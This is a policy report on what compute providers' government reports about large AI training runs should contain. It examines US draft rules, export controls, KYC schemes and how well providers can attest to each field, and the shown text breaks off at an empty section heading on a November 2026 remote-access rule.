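# What compute-provider reports on large AI training runs should contain

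## What a compute-provider report is and who would file it

A compute-provider report is a notice to a government about a large AI training run, filed by the company that supplies the chips rather than the company that trains the model. It names the customer and outlines the run's size, timing and location. Some proposals would have the provider add the purpose of the model, the design of the hardware and the precautions around it.

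The idea comes from banking. US law requires firms to report cash transactions above $10,000, and know-your-customer (KYC) rules require banks to identify their clients. In September 2023 the news site Semafor reported that the White House was considering a similar duty for cloud companies such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon. In January 2024 the Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, proposed a rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), that would have required US providers to report large training runs by foreign customers. The department has not adopted that duty. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, a database entry that reproduces the draft, marks it as not enacted, and Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order*, a tracker entry, lists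 no step after the consultation closed on 29 April 2024.

### Training runs, accelerators and operations

A training run is the computation in which a model learns from data. A model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights. During training, the model processes a batch of data and produces an output, and an algorithm measures the output's error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. This cycle repeats a very large number of times. The Commerce Department described the process in similar terms in a May 2025 policy statement, which the law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2025) summarised. The 2024 draft was broader and covered "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power". Neither definition specifies where one run stops and the next begins, which matters when a legal duty depends on a run's size.

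Most of the work in each cycle is multiplication and addition on big tables of numbers. Developers do it on accelerators, chips built for this arithmetic, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. A single chip would take too long to train a leading model, so developers divide the job among many accelerators, which constantly exchange results over a fast network. Accelerators connected this way form a cluster. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) reports that frontier models ran on clusters of thousands to tens of thousands of accelerators, and that training them required chips in one physical place. The need for a single location has since weakened. Rahman (2026) notes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that developers still prefer large clusters, but that newer methods make it more feasible to train on scattered hardware. Several providers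 could each host part of such a run, and none of them would see all of it.

The usual measure of a run's size is the number of arithmetic operations it performs, most of which are floating-point operations (FLOP). For example, 10,000 accelerator chips, each with a peak speed of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, perform about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations if they run for 90 days at 40 per cent of that peak. One such chip would need about 2,500 years. A count of operations describes the work better than a count of chips or days, because half as many chips running for twice as long would give the same total. A US export rule of January 2025, since withdrawn, set a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which the newsletter SemiAnalysis put at twice the training computation of Meta's Llama 405B model.

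Egan and Heim (2023) argue in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that more computation typically brings greater capability, so the number of operations in a training run gives a rough sign of what a model may be able to do before anyone can test it. The number is also easy to obtain, because providers bill by the chip-hour and can convert hours into operations without looking at the customer's code or data.

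A compute threshold is still a crude measure. Better algorithms get the same result from less computation, so a fixed threshold becomes outdated, and Egan and Heim accept that governments would have to revise it regularly. Some worrying systems use far less computation than the threshold. Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher, gave Semafor the example of facial recognition, and Egan and Heim acknowledge that this is also true of certain models that raise concerns about biochemical weapons.

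### The kinds of provider

Heim and colleagues chose the term "compute provider" over "cloud company" to include firms that supply computing power mainly to themselves. The firms the term covers differ a good deal in what they control and know.

Large cloud companies are the most familiar compute providers. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google held about two-thirds of a roughly $180 billion market for rented computing infrastructure in 2024, according to Allison and Triolo's *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (2024). The cloud company controls the physical machines and the network between them, and the customer controls the operating system and the software it installs. The provider has the contract, the payment details and the hours of use on each type of chip, while the customer has the training data, the code and the model. Heim and Egan told the US government in *Accessing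 Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* that standard billing alone lets a provider track how much computing power each customer uses.

Companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, called "neoclouds", operate in the same way but offer a narrower product. The 2024 draft treated them the same as the giants. Its definition of a provider covered both companies that split one machine among many customers and companies that rent out whole "bare-metal" servers. A company that rents out whole servers probably sees less of what happens on them, but it still has the contract and the invoices.

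A reseller buys capacity from another provider and sells it on. The original provider runs the machines and logs their use, but its customer is the reseller, and only the reseller deals with the company training the model. The Commerce Department tried to address this in the text that AGORA reproduces. A foreign reseller would report to the US provider within 15 days, and the provider would pass the report to the department within 30 days of the transaction.

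Landlords supply a building, electricity and cooling to a tenant that brings its own chips. The tenant controls the machines and holds the records of their use. The landlord has a lease, a log of who enters and an electricity meter. Large training runs draw high power steadily for long periods, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out, so meter readings can help detect one, but they cannot identify the tenant's customers. The 2024 draft did not require landlords to file. In one of its worked examples, a US company trains a model for a foreign client on equipment in a third company's building, and the company doing the training must report.

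Some developers own their clusters. Meta uses its computing power mostly for its own purposes, and Google is both a cloud company and a developer. When such a company trains its own model, it controls the machines and holds all the technical and commercial records, but there is no outside customer or invoice. Heim and colleagues would apply the duty to these companies anyway, so that they could not escape it by declining to call themselves customers. Egan and Heim had been more tentative in 2023. They thought it could be desirable for such companies to monitor and record their own use, and asked for more research. A developer's report on its own cluster can alert a government to a training run, but it does not give the government an independent check on the developer's honesty.

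### Why governments would ask the provider

One purpose of these reports is early warning. In Semafor's example, a company in the Middle East starts building a powerful language model on Amazon's cloud, and a report from Amazon alerts US authorities while the work is still under way. The warning can come even sooner, because customers often specify the total amount of computing power when they sign the contract. If they buy it bit by bit instead, Egan and Heim propose that the provider keep a running total and begin its checks before the customer reaches the threshold.

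The other purpose is to give governments a source of information independent of the developer. Governments that oversee AI depend heavily on what developers report about themselves, and Heim and colleagues warn that developers have growing incentives to obscure the facts. Providers keep their own records for billing, and a developer that omits a run from its report or understates its size cannot easily change those records. Provider reports would also be easier to administer, because few companies can host frontier training and each large provider serves several developers.

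This independence has limits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* treats provider billing records as useful but incomplete, because they don't cover hardware that developers own, and no single provider's records show the full size of a run that the customer has split across several providers. Commercial ties also weaken the independence. In 2023 Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI, and Semafor observed that under such a rule Microsoft would have to report any start-up that rented its machines to build a rival to ChatGPT.

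Foreign customers and their governments also object that the reports would go to Washington. Allison and Triolo describe a group of French AI experts who warned President Macron about privacy and trade secrets. They suggest that developers report to their own governments and that cloud companies only confirm that a notification took place. This would keep the cloud companies as a second source and send much less information abroad, but it would work only among governments that trust one another's reporting.

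### How the report differs from neighbouring documents

A developer's report covers some of the same information as a provider's. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists notice to the government before a frontier run, and the sharing of safety-test results, separately from reports on large data centers and large foreign cloud jobs. The developer knows what data it used, how it designed the model and what its tests found, which a provider ordinarily does not. But the provider can give its own account of the hardware, separate from the developer's.

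A KYC record stays in the provider's files, so it doesn't alert a government that a training run is happening. Under the 2024 draft, a provider would have collected names, addresses, means of payment and beneficial owners (people who control a customer or own at least a quarter of it) for every foreign customer, whether or not that customer trained anything. It would have kept the record for at least two years after the account closed or was last used. Heim and colleagues think providers should in many cases keep information internally and release it only when the law requires, for instance under a warrant, but they name large training runs as a case where regulators may want a report without having to ask. The KYC record would supply one field of that report, the customer's identity.

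An application for an export licence is a request for permission, unlike a compute-provider report. One example comes from a US rule in force since 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides significant computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which measures how fast chips can work, not how much work they have done. Before the rule, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), US export controls did not bar data centers from offering remote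 access to customers in places where shipping the same chips would need a licence. The rule's aim, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is to treat remote access more like physical shipment.

The licence requirement can therefore apply where nobody is training a model, and may not apply to a very large run for a customer from an unrestricted country. A report, by contrast, concerns a particular run, and the provider does not have to wait for approval. A government may still act on the report. The 2024 draft, for example, would have let the Commerce Secretary order providers to refuse or restrict certain foreign accounts.

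### The short list and the long list

Proposals for the contents of a report fall between two lists.

| Field | What it covers | Short report | Long report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identity | Who is renting the machines, and who owns or controls that customer | Yes | Yes |
| Estimated operations | The size of the run | Yes | Yes |
| Dates | When the run starts and ends | Yes | Yes |
| Location | Where the accelerators stand | Yes | Yes |
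| Cluster configuration | The type and number of accelerators and the network between them | No | Yes |
| Intended use | What the model is for | No | Yes |
| Security and safety measures | How the developer protects the weights and tests the model | No | Yes |

Proposals differ on whether a provider should have to report facts that it can learn only by asking its customer. Heim and colleagues conclude that providers could probably use data they already collect to tell whether a job is a large training run and how much computing power it has consumed. However, providers could not learn finer details, such as what data went into the model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data. Allison and Triolo expected cloud companies to rely on customers for information about the customers' own safety-testing practices and history of security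 breaches. A government that receives such statements through the provider gets them in one place, alongside the hardware record, but the customer is still their only source.

The cluster configuration is an extra field that the provider knows first hand, because customers generally specify the type of cluster and the networking when they order, as Egan and Heim note. The provider can just as easily collect a statement of what the customer plans to do with the machines, but Egan and Heim found that these statements can be difficult to verify, partly because some providers sell "confidential computing" services that make it technically impossible for them to look at a customer's data.

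## What it means for a provider to attest to a field

To attest to a statement is to make it formally and take responsibility for its accuracy. A provider that files a report attests to every field in it, but it does not know every field equally well. For example, it can count the accelerators it assigned to a customer, but it usually has to rely on the customer's account of how the model was tested.

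### Four grades of statement

The strength of a statement depends on what record supports it, who made that record, and whether the provider could tell if the statement were false. These three criteria give four grades of strength.

| Grade | Supporting record | Who made the record | Could the provider find out that the statement is false? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | Logs, meters or invoices | The provider | Yes, from its own records | Hours for which a customer had the accelerators |
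| Checked | The customer's statement and separate evidence, such as a company register | The customer and an independent source | Usually, if the evidence is genuine | The customer's legal name |
| Estimated | The provider's records and a stated assumption | The provider | Partly: it can recheck the inputs and the arithmetic, but perhaps not the assumption | Operations performed |
| Relayed | The customer's statement alone | The customer | No, except by chance | Results of the customer's safety tests |

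A grade applies to a particular statement, and one field can contain several statements. The end date of a training run, for example, can include the date the customer's reservation ends, which is observed because the provider's booking system shows it. It can also include the date the customer plans to finish training, which the provider can only relay.

A statement counts as relayed only if the provider has no way to check it. Heim and colleagues describe a customer that says it trained several small models rather than one large one. The provider can compare that claim with its usage records and flag a mismatch. If it skips this comparison, it should not present the claim as one it had no way to check.

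The grades describe what a filer can know and do not measure its honesty. A company that trains a model on its own cluster can observe every field. But Heim and colleagues see unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting when the provider and developer are the same firm or close partners. They suggest whistleblower schemes and direct inspections for such cases.

### What providers already hold

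Heim and colleagues studied the privacy policies of six companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and CoreWeave, and interviewed six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024. They sorted the data providers might hold into five categories.

**Customer information** includes names, billing addresses, card details and the network addresses from which customers connect. Providers already collect it, but customers can fake much of it. A provider can therefore make a checked statement about a name typed into a sign-up form only after comparing the name with something else. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) would have created a reporting duty and required providers to check enough to form a "reasonable belief" about who the customer is.

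**Billing records** show what hardware the customer ordered and how many hours the customer used it. They are the best source of observed statements because Heim and colleagues judge that customers would find them very difficult or impossible to alter. But no major provider publishes exactly how it measures and invoices usage, so a government relying on the figures might want to audit the meters.

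**Cluster measurements** cover electricity use and the traffic between servers, which providers collect to keep the service running. A customer can disguise its work by changing how the job runs, though this probably slows the job down. The meter readings are still accurate, so they remain observed facts. Any conclusion drawn from them about what kind of job is running is an estimate, and the disguise can make that estimate wrong.

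**Server measurements** show how busy the accelerators are and how fast data moves through their memory. Some providers collect these too. Accelerators also contain performance counters, which record the instructions a chip has executed and come closest to a direct count of operations. Heim and colleagues found that tracking an individual customer this closely would be unusual, and that a provider would have to explain it in its terms of service.

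**Workload information** means the customer's code, training data and training settings. Providers do not collect it, and typically cannot keep or inspect it "by design". They open customer data without permission only when they must to keep the cluster healthy or comply with the law. Unless the customer agrees to share workload information, a provider can only relay what the customer says about it.

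### How the type of service changes what a provider can see

A provider's view of its customer's work depends heavily on what it sells.

In a managed service, the provider handles some of the configuration or maintenance as well as the hardware, and sometimes does the training itself. In a worked example in the U.S. Department of Commerce's draft, a US company agrees to train a model for a foreign customer, and the model's specifications fall below the reporting threshold. After training starts, changes to the procedure or new findings about the model's abilities give the company reason to believe that the model will cross the threshold, and the deal becomes reportable. Such a company works directly with the model and can observe facts that other providers only hear about. But "managed" also covers providers that only keep the operating system up to date and may never open a training file.

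A virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs on all or part of a physical server. The provider controls the hypervisor, the software layer between the two, and can take measurements there. It can often see how hard the chips are working, although it does not ordinarily read the customer's data.

A customer that rents a bare-metal server is responsible for all the software on it. Heim and colleagues list accelerator use and performance counters as difficult to collect in this case. The provider still has power readings, traffic volumes and invoices, but its estimate of the operations performed has to rely more on assumptions.

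Confidential computing uses hardware encryption to protect a customer's data and model weights from the provider, even where the provider controls the hypervisor. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this works on a recent generation of Nvidia accelerators. The main processor places the customer's virtual machine in encrypted memory, and the provider's software never holds the keys. The accelerators start up in a confidential mode, and the hardware encrypts their links to the processor and to each other.

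Engineers use "attestation" to mean a step in which chips produce evidence of how they are configured, and the accelerator releases its encryption keys only after that evidence passes a check. This lets a customer confirm that the machine is in the right state. Attestation in this sense is separate from a provider's duty to answer to a government for the contents of a report.

How completely the provider is shut out depends on the chip generation. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that Nvidia's earlier H100 encrypted transfers between processor and accelerator but protected neither the accelerator's memory nor the direct links between accelerators. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips closed both gaps. Outsiders still can't easily judge the protection because, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), Nvidia has published little about exactly what several security components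 do. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) adds that customers must also trust the cloud company to guard the machines against physical attack.

*The Serialized Bridge* (2026) explains that even on Blackwell, the host system manages the switches that join the accelerators, and can assign the accelerators to customers in groups of one, two, four or eight. The provider therefore knows how many accelerators a customer has and for how long, but not what they are computing.

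Confidential computing has so far been used mainly to run finished models, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, though developers can also use it for training. If it spreads to large training runs, providers will have to relay some statements that they could otherwise have checked. But the same hardware might let a customer prove one fact, such as that it ran a particular safety test, without revealing anything else, and the provider could then report that fact as checked. In 2024 Heim and colleagues wrote that these methods still needed full validation in production use.

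### When the duty to report begins

Under the U.S. Department of Commerce's draft, a provider had to file within 15 days of a reportable transaction, or of having "knowledge" that one had occurred. The draft took its definition of knowledge from U.S. export-control law, where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines it to include both certainty and awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen. Officials can infer that awareness from evidence that a person consciously disregarded known facts or willfully avoided learning the facts. A commentary published by NYU says the standard targets "willful blindness" and has been part of the export rules since 1996.

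A provider could meet this standard without seeing any code. An order for tens of thousands of accelerators on a fast network makes large-scale training much more likely, as Heim and colleagues observe, and the provider has a record of that order. The definition does not by itself require a provider to inspect a customer's data, but the draft did require providers to describe to the department the tools they use to detect reportable runs.

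In the notice that accompanied the draft, the U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) used broader wording, saying that a provider would commit a violation if it failed to report a transaction it "knows or should know" about. "Should know" could cover a provider that was merely careless, so the proposal left some doubt about how hard providers would have to look for such transactions.

### What the certificate covers

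Anyone filing a report under the U.S. Department of Commerce's draft had to certify that it was "true, correct, and complete". The certification covered the whole report, including cybersecurity practices that a provider might know about only from its customer. A provider that later gained knowledge that the report had been inaccurate when filed had 15 days to correct it. "Knowledge" had the same broad meaning here, so a provider could not avoid the deadline by ignoring a warning.

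A customer's later change of plans does not make an honest forecast "inaccurate when filed". But another clause treated statements to the department as remaining in effect until the filer notified it of a change, so a cautious provider would probably have sent an update.

The draft prohibited false or misleading statements to the U.S. Department of Commerce, and the wording did not require intent. The maximum civil penalty was $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. On a $100 million contract, the maximum would be $200 million. Wilful violations could bring a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. The department expected unintentional violations to lead more often to civil penalties.

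The certificate for a relayed field could mean that the customer's statement is true or only that the customer made it, and the draft did not specify which. If the provider vouches for the truth, then a provider that accurately repeats a customer's lie has filed a false report and risks a fine over something it could not check. It would have good reason to demand access to the customer's systems, or to write something too vague to be wrong. Vouching only that the customer made the statement is much safer for the provider, but it gives the government no extra reason to believe the customer.

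The word "complete" is another difficulty, because the draft did not say whether a provider could enter "unknown" if a customer refused to answer a question. The department could have settled this in the form it planned to issue.

The US Treasury faced a similar problem when its financial-crime unit, FinCEN, wrote a rule requiring companies to report their owners. A company had to certify that the information was "true, correct and complete", including what it reported about other people, according to the law firm BCLP's summary, *New Federal Anti-Crime Rule Requires Millions of Businesses to Report True Ownership*. According to a comment letter by the banking trade group BPI (2023), FinCEN expected companies to verify what their owners told them before reporting it, and some commenters worried about the certification because of the penalties.

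The Treasury scheme was more lenient in other ways. The statute behind it prohibited wilful falsehoods, and FinCEN (2022) allowed 30 days for corrections instead of the 14 it had first proposed. Ownership is also easier to verify than AI training, because an owner can produce a passport or a share register, while a compute provider has no comparable document for checking a claim about data it cannot open.

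A narrower certificate would better fit fields that relay a customer's statement. The provider could certify that the customer made the statement on a given date and that the provider knows of nothing that contradicts it. The provider would still have a real duty. If "knowledge" includes conscious disregard, the provider could not safely sign while its own usage records suggested the statement was false.

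### The same sentence from two providers

Suppose two providers each report on a foreign customer's model, and both write, "This is a general-purpose language model, and its training data contains no genetic sequences." One provider ran the training as a managed service. Its engineers loaded the data, configured the job and watched it run. The other rented out bare-metal servers and copied the sentence from a form its customer had filled in. Both certify that their reports are true, correct and complete.

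Now suppose the sentence is false in both cases. The managed-service provider has access to the files and could have discovered the error by running a search. Opening a few files would not have been enough, because the sentence is about everything in a very large data set. If the provider had run the search and kept the results, its sentence would have rested on its own observation. If its engineers noticed genetic data and ignored it, or avoided looking because they expected to find some, they would probably meet the "knowledge" standard.

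The bare-metal provider has invoices, power readings and traffic volumes, which would not reliably show whether the data was web pages or genomes. It would probably learn the truth only from an outside source, such as a whistleblower or a news story, and would have 15 days from then to make a correction.

An official who receives the two reports cannot tell them apart. If the customer has also told the government directly that its data contains no genetic sequences, the managed-service provider's search gives the official a second source for that claim. The bare-metal provider's report only repeats what the customer said, so an official who treats it as confirmation counts the same statement twice. Under the draft, the two providers would also face the same maximum penalties for contracts of the same value, although only the managed-service provider could have caught the error.

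The same claim can get a different grade if the provider's evidence for it changes. If the managed-service customer encrypts its data and trains inside a confidential-computing system, its provider can only relay the claim. If the bare-metal customer lets an independent auditor search the data and sends the provider the result, that provider can report the claim as checked. A form could show this by asking for the grade and the supporting record beside each answer. Before the audit, the bare-metal provider's entry would read "relayed: customer questionnaire", with the date.

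## What rules and proposals have asked providers to report

The US Commerce Department's January 2024 draft comes closer than any other official text to a full compute-provider report, but the department never adopted it. Other rules and proposals contain parts of the same idea. Some require developers to report, and others require similar facts from companies seeking permission to export chips.

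Egan and Heim published their know-your-customer scheme in 2023. That October, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to propose reporting requirements for providers and to collect reports from developers and owners of large clusters. In September 2024, the department proposed a standing rule for developers and cluster owners. California's legislature passed SB 1047 the same year, which included duties for companies operating large clusters.

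Three export-control measures also gather information about data centers or their customers. In October 2024 the department opened its "validated end-user" program, a form of advance approval, to foreign data centers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set conditions for selling certain chips to China. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) deals with chips that customers use remotely.

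| Text | Who reports or applies | Trigger | Main information | Timing | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim's scheme (2023) | Compute providers | Customer above a threshold of operations who fits a "high-risk" profile | Customer's identity and owners; purpose and usage stay on file | Checks before the customer crosses the threshold | Research proposal |
| Executive Order 14110, developer and cluster reports (October 2023) | Developers; owners of large clusters | Model above 10<sup>26</sup> operations; cluster with a peak of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second | Training plans, security, test results; cluster's location and capacity | Ongoing | Revoked January 2025 |
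| Draft section 7.308 (January 2024) | US providers, including on behalf of foreign resellers | Foreign customer's deal that could lead to a qualifying training run | Identity, payment, operations, dates, training practices, cybersecurity | Within 15 days | Not adopted |
| California SB 1047, cluster clause (2024) | Cluster operators | Customer using enough computing power to train a covered model | Identity, payment, business purpose, access records | Records for seven years, produced on request | Vetoed September 2024 |
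| Developer and cluster proposal (September 2024) | US developers and cluster owners | Similar to the executive order | Notice of activity, then answers to questions | Quarterly; 30 days for answers | Not final when the order fell |
| Data-center validated end-user programme (October 2024) | Foreign data centers | Application for approved status | Customers, security, planned use of chips | On application and afterwards | Adopted, then reworked in January 2025 by a rule since rescinded |
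| Chip-export rule (January 2026) | Exporters | Licence application for certain chips going to China or Macau | Remote users, customer checks, physical security | Before export | Effective 15 January 2026 |
| Remote-access rule (November 2026) | Exporters, re-exporters and transferors, including some data centers | More than 12,000,000 TPP for companies tied to certain countries | Licence application, backed by checks on ownership | Before the transaction; 90 days for existing services | Effective 19 November 2026, as an interim final rule |

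### Egan and Heim: report only high-risk customers

Egan and Heim wanted providers to check every customer who used more than a set number of computing operations, but to report only those who fit a profile set by the government. They suggested starting at roughly the number of operations used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, a threshold only a handful of models would have met at the time. Because GPT-4 had cost an estimated $50 million to train, they expected that the affected companies could afford to comply.

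The provider would keep such a customer's proof of incorporation, registered address and tax number, and the names of its directors, senior managers and board members. It would also record the dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and identity-document numbers of key staff and beneficial owners. The provider would check these details against government registers and get a broad description of what the customer wanted the machines for. If the customer sublet the machines, the provider would also look into the subtenants.

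The provider would keep most of this to itself. It would file a report if, for example, the customer was on a US sanctions list, had strong ties to a country of concern, or had no clear source of funds. The list of possible warning signs also includes a request for far more computing power than developers typically use for leading models. Such a request could come from an American company with nothing unusual about its ownership.

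The government would therefore learn about suspicious customers but not about every large run. This would limit how much private data is shared, but officials could not use the reports to count frontier training runs, and the scheme would depend heavily on how well they drew up the profile. Egan and Heim's list has no separate entries for a run's operations, dates or location.

A legal duty to report may not be enough without enforcement. US regulators did not enforce the bank reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply only after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston.

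### The January 2024 draft, field by field

The Commerce Department chose to cover every qualifying run by a foreign customer, suspicious or not. Executive Order 14110 had required the report to include only the foreign person's identity and the existence of a qualifying training run. The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged this minimum in the notice accompanying its draft. The department chose to add everything else in section 7.308(d).

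The draft would have required providers to report transactions "by, for, or on behalf of a foreign person" that could result in the training of a large model with potential uses in malicious cyber activity. AGORA's copy of the draft gives no threshold in operations. The department planned to publish the technical conditions later, in interpretive rules. Until then, the executive order set an interim threshold of more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations on a single-site cluster with a peak speed of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second.

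The draft used "transaction" broadly, to cover proposed deals as well as completed ones. In one of its examples, a US company invests in a foreign firm and pays partly in credits for the use of its own machines. The investor must report the deal if it has reason to believe that the firm will use the credits to train a qualifying model. An American company did not have to report a run it carried out for itself, however large.

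The first half of the report covered the customer. The provider would give the customer's legal name and any other names it traded under, its principal places of business, the jurisdiction whose law governed it, and its beneficial owners, including the ultimate one. The provider would also give payment details, including the card number or cryptocurrency wallet, along with an email address, a telephone number, and the IP addresses from which the customer used or administered the account, with the date and time of each access.

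Nearly all of this repeated what the provider would already have collected when it opened the account. Including it would have saved officials from requesting the file, but it would also have put a good deal of personal and financial data into every report, even those on customers nobody was concerned about.

The second half concerned the training run and had four entries.

The provider first had to give the "estimated number of computational operations" used in the run. "Used" suggests a finished run, but the report was due within 15 days of the deal, when training might not have begun. The figure would often have been a forecast. The draft did not require the provider to explain its method or give a range, so two providers could have reported the same job differently.

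The next entry was the anticipated start and completion dates. The provider had to send the actual dates later only if the department asked for them.

The third entry, for "training practices", included "the model of the primary AI used in the training run accelerators". The phrase makes no sense as written. The drafters probably meant "the model of the primary AI accelerators used in the training run", since that requires moving only one word. This would mean the type of chip, which a provider could report from its own inventory. Alternatively, the department could have wanted the name or type of the AI model, which perhaps only the developer knows.

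The repair also leaves "training practices" unexplained. The phrase could cover the choice of data, the training algorithm or how the developer divides the job among chips. A provider certifying that its report was complete would have had to guess how much of this the department wanted.

The last entry, cybersecurity, covered policies for storing and protecting the trained weights, and any incident in the previous four years that had given someone unauthorised access to weights or source code or had caused other major damage. The draft did not specify whose policies and incidents it meant. A cloud company can describe the locks and access controls in its own buildings, but a developer may also keep copies of the weights elsewhere and may never have told the cloud company about a past theft.

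The draft required the provider to report where the customer made its training request, but not where the accelerators were. If a customer in Dubai ordered a run in Virginia, the form would have recorded only Dubai. The draft also did not require the number of accelerators, the design of the network, the purpose of the model or the results of safety tests. It therefore matches neither the short report nor the long one, because it omits the accelerators' location, which belongs in the short report, and includes security measures from the long one.

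The department could have filled these gaps by requesting more information after reading a report. Its requests could have covered activities or risks that raised national-security concerns, and the provider would have had 15 days to answer. This power weakens the case for putting every possible question on the first form, because officials could have asked about the network or the purpose of a model in the few cases where they needed to know.

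Under the draft, a provider with a strong programme against abuse could apply for an exemption from the customer-identification rules, but an exempt provider would still have had to file training reports.

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, which removed the specific instruction behind section 7.308. The customer-identification rules were based on a different order, Executive Order 13984, which Trump had signed in January 2021. The revocation did not affect that order.

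### Reports from developers and cluster owners

Executive Order 14110 also called for two reports that applied whether or not the customer was foreign. Developers of the most capable models would tell the government about their training plans, the physical and digital security around training, who owned and held the weights, and the results of adversarial safety tests. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster would report its existence, location and total computing power.

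The order set interim thresholds. A model qualified if its training used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> if the developer trained it mainly on biological sequence data. A cluster qualified if its machines stood in one data center, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second and could in theory perform 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, which takes about 100,000 chips at 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second each. At 40 per cent of its peak, a cluster at this threshold would need about 29 days to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so the two thresholds are reasonably consistent.

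Many compute providers would have had to file the cluster report, because it was required of any cloud company that owned a qualifying cluster. The report would have covered the hardware but not the customer or the job. Under the January 2024 draft, a report would have included the customer's name and an estimate of the training run, but not the site. An official could have tried to match the two filings, but the match would have been uncertain if a provider had several large clusters.

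In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed to turn these one-off instructions into a regular survey. US companies would notify it each quarter if they had carried out a training run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, had acquired a large cluster, or planned to do either within six months. The Bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The Bureau also raised the network speed in the definition of a cluster to 300 gigabits per second and estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds.

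The notice covered planned as well as completed work, so the government could have learned of a run before training started. But the developer, not the provider, would have reported a run on rented machines, so the government would still have had no second account of it. The Bureau had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked the order.

### Duties in other legislation

Statutes on frontier AI have tended to regulate developers. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, requires developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to publish information about their models and report serious safety incidents. It places no such duties on the companies that rent them chips.

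The European Union's AI Act requires a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks after the training of its general-purpose model passes 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or after the company learns that it will. The Act calls this company the "provider", meaning the supplier of the model rather than of the computing power, so in this report's terms the notification is a developer's report.

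California's SB 1047 would have applied to anyone operating a large cluster whose customer used enough computing power to train a covered model. A covered model was, broadly, one that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and over $100 million to train. The operator would have had to record the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose, assess whether the customer intended to train such a model, and log the internet addresses used for access. It would also have had to be able to shut down the customer's job promptly.

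Unlike the federal draft, this clause covered American and foreign customers alike. The operator would have kept a record for seven years and shown it to the state's attorney general only on request, so the record could have helped an investigation but would have given no advance warning. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

### What data centers and exporters disclose to get chips

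The validated end-user programme lets approved foreign companies receive controlled US goods without a separate licence for each shipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security extended it to data centers in October 2024. Applicants had to describe their current and prospective customers, how they would use the chips, and how they protected the site and its computers. They also had to accept on-site reviews by US officials.

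The programme gave the government a direct source at the data center and let it verify some of the answers in person. It covered the facility and its customers in general, and a list of prospective customers would not have shown which of them later trained a large model, or when. The January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule reorganised the programme, but the department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

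The January 2026 chip-export rule collects some of the same information through the exporter. It applies to chips below 21,000 TPP and a set memory speed, including Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. US policy had been to presume denial of licences to export these chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security now considers applications case by case if the buyer is in China or Macau and the exporter meets a list of conditions.

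One condition requires the exporter to list any intended remote users who will rent the chips through a cloud service and are located in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or have their headquarters or ultimate parent there. The exporter must also describe the physical security at the receiving site and the checks the recipient uses to keep out prohibited users, such as military-intelligence bodies.

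The exporter usually has to get these facts from someone else. A customer gives its name to a Chinese cloud company, which gives it to the exporter, which gives it to the US government. The Bureau intends to confirm relevant parts of the application routinely, but a false name could pass through both companies before anyone checked it.

The rule is much stricter about the chips themselves. An independent laboratory in the United States, with no financial interest in any party to the sale, must test a sample from each shipment and certify its performance before the shipment leaves. The rule does not require a comparable independent check of the list of remote users, which is harder to verify and at least as important for preventing misuse.

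If the recipient rents out computing power, the rule also requires the exporter to verify that neither the recipient nor its cloud users will transfer weights trained on the chips to anyone not named in the licence unless the Bureau agrees. Somebody has to know which models customers trained on which machines to keep that promise. The application has no field for the operations or dates of any training run, so the government would not have a list of the models the promise covers.

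The Bureau expected the change to add about 100 applications a year and 28.3 hours of paperwork in total. That is about 17 minutes per application, which looks low for a task that includes collecting a foreign cloud company's customer list and a description of its security.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

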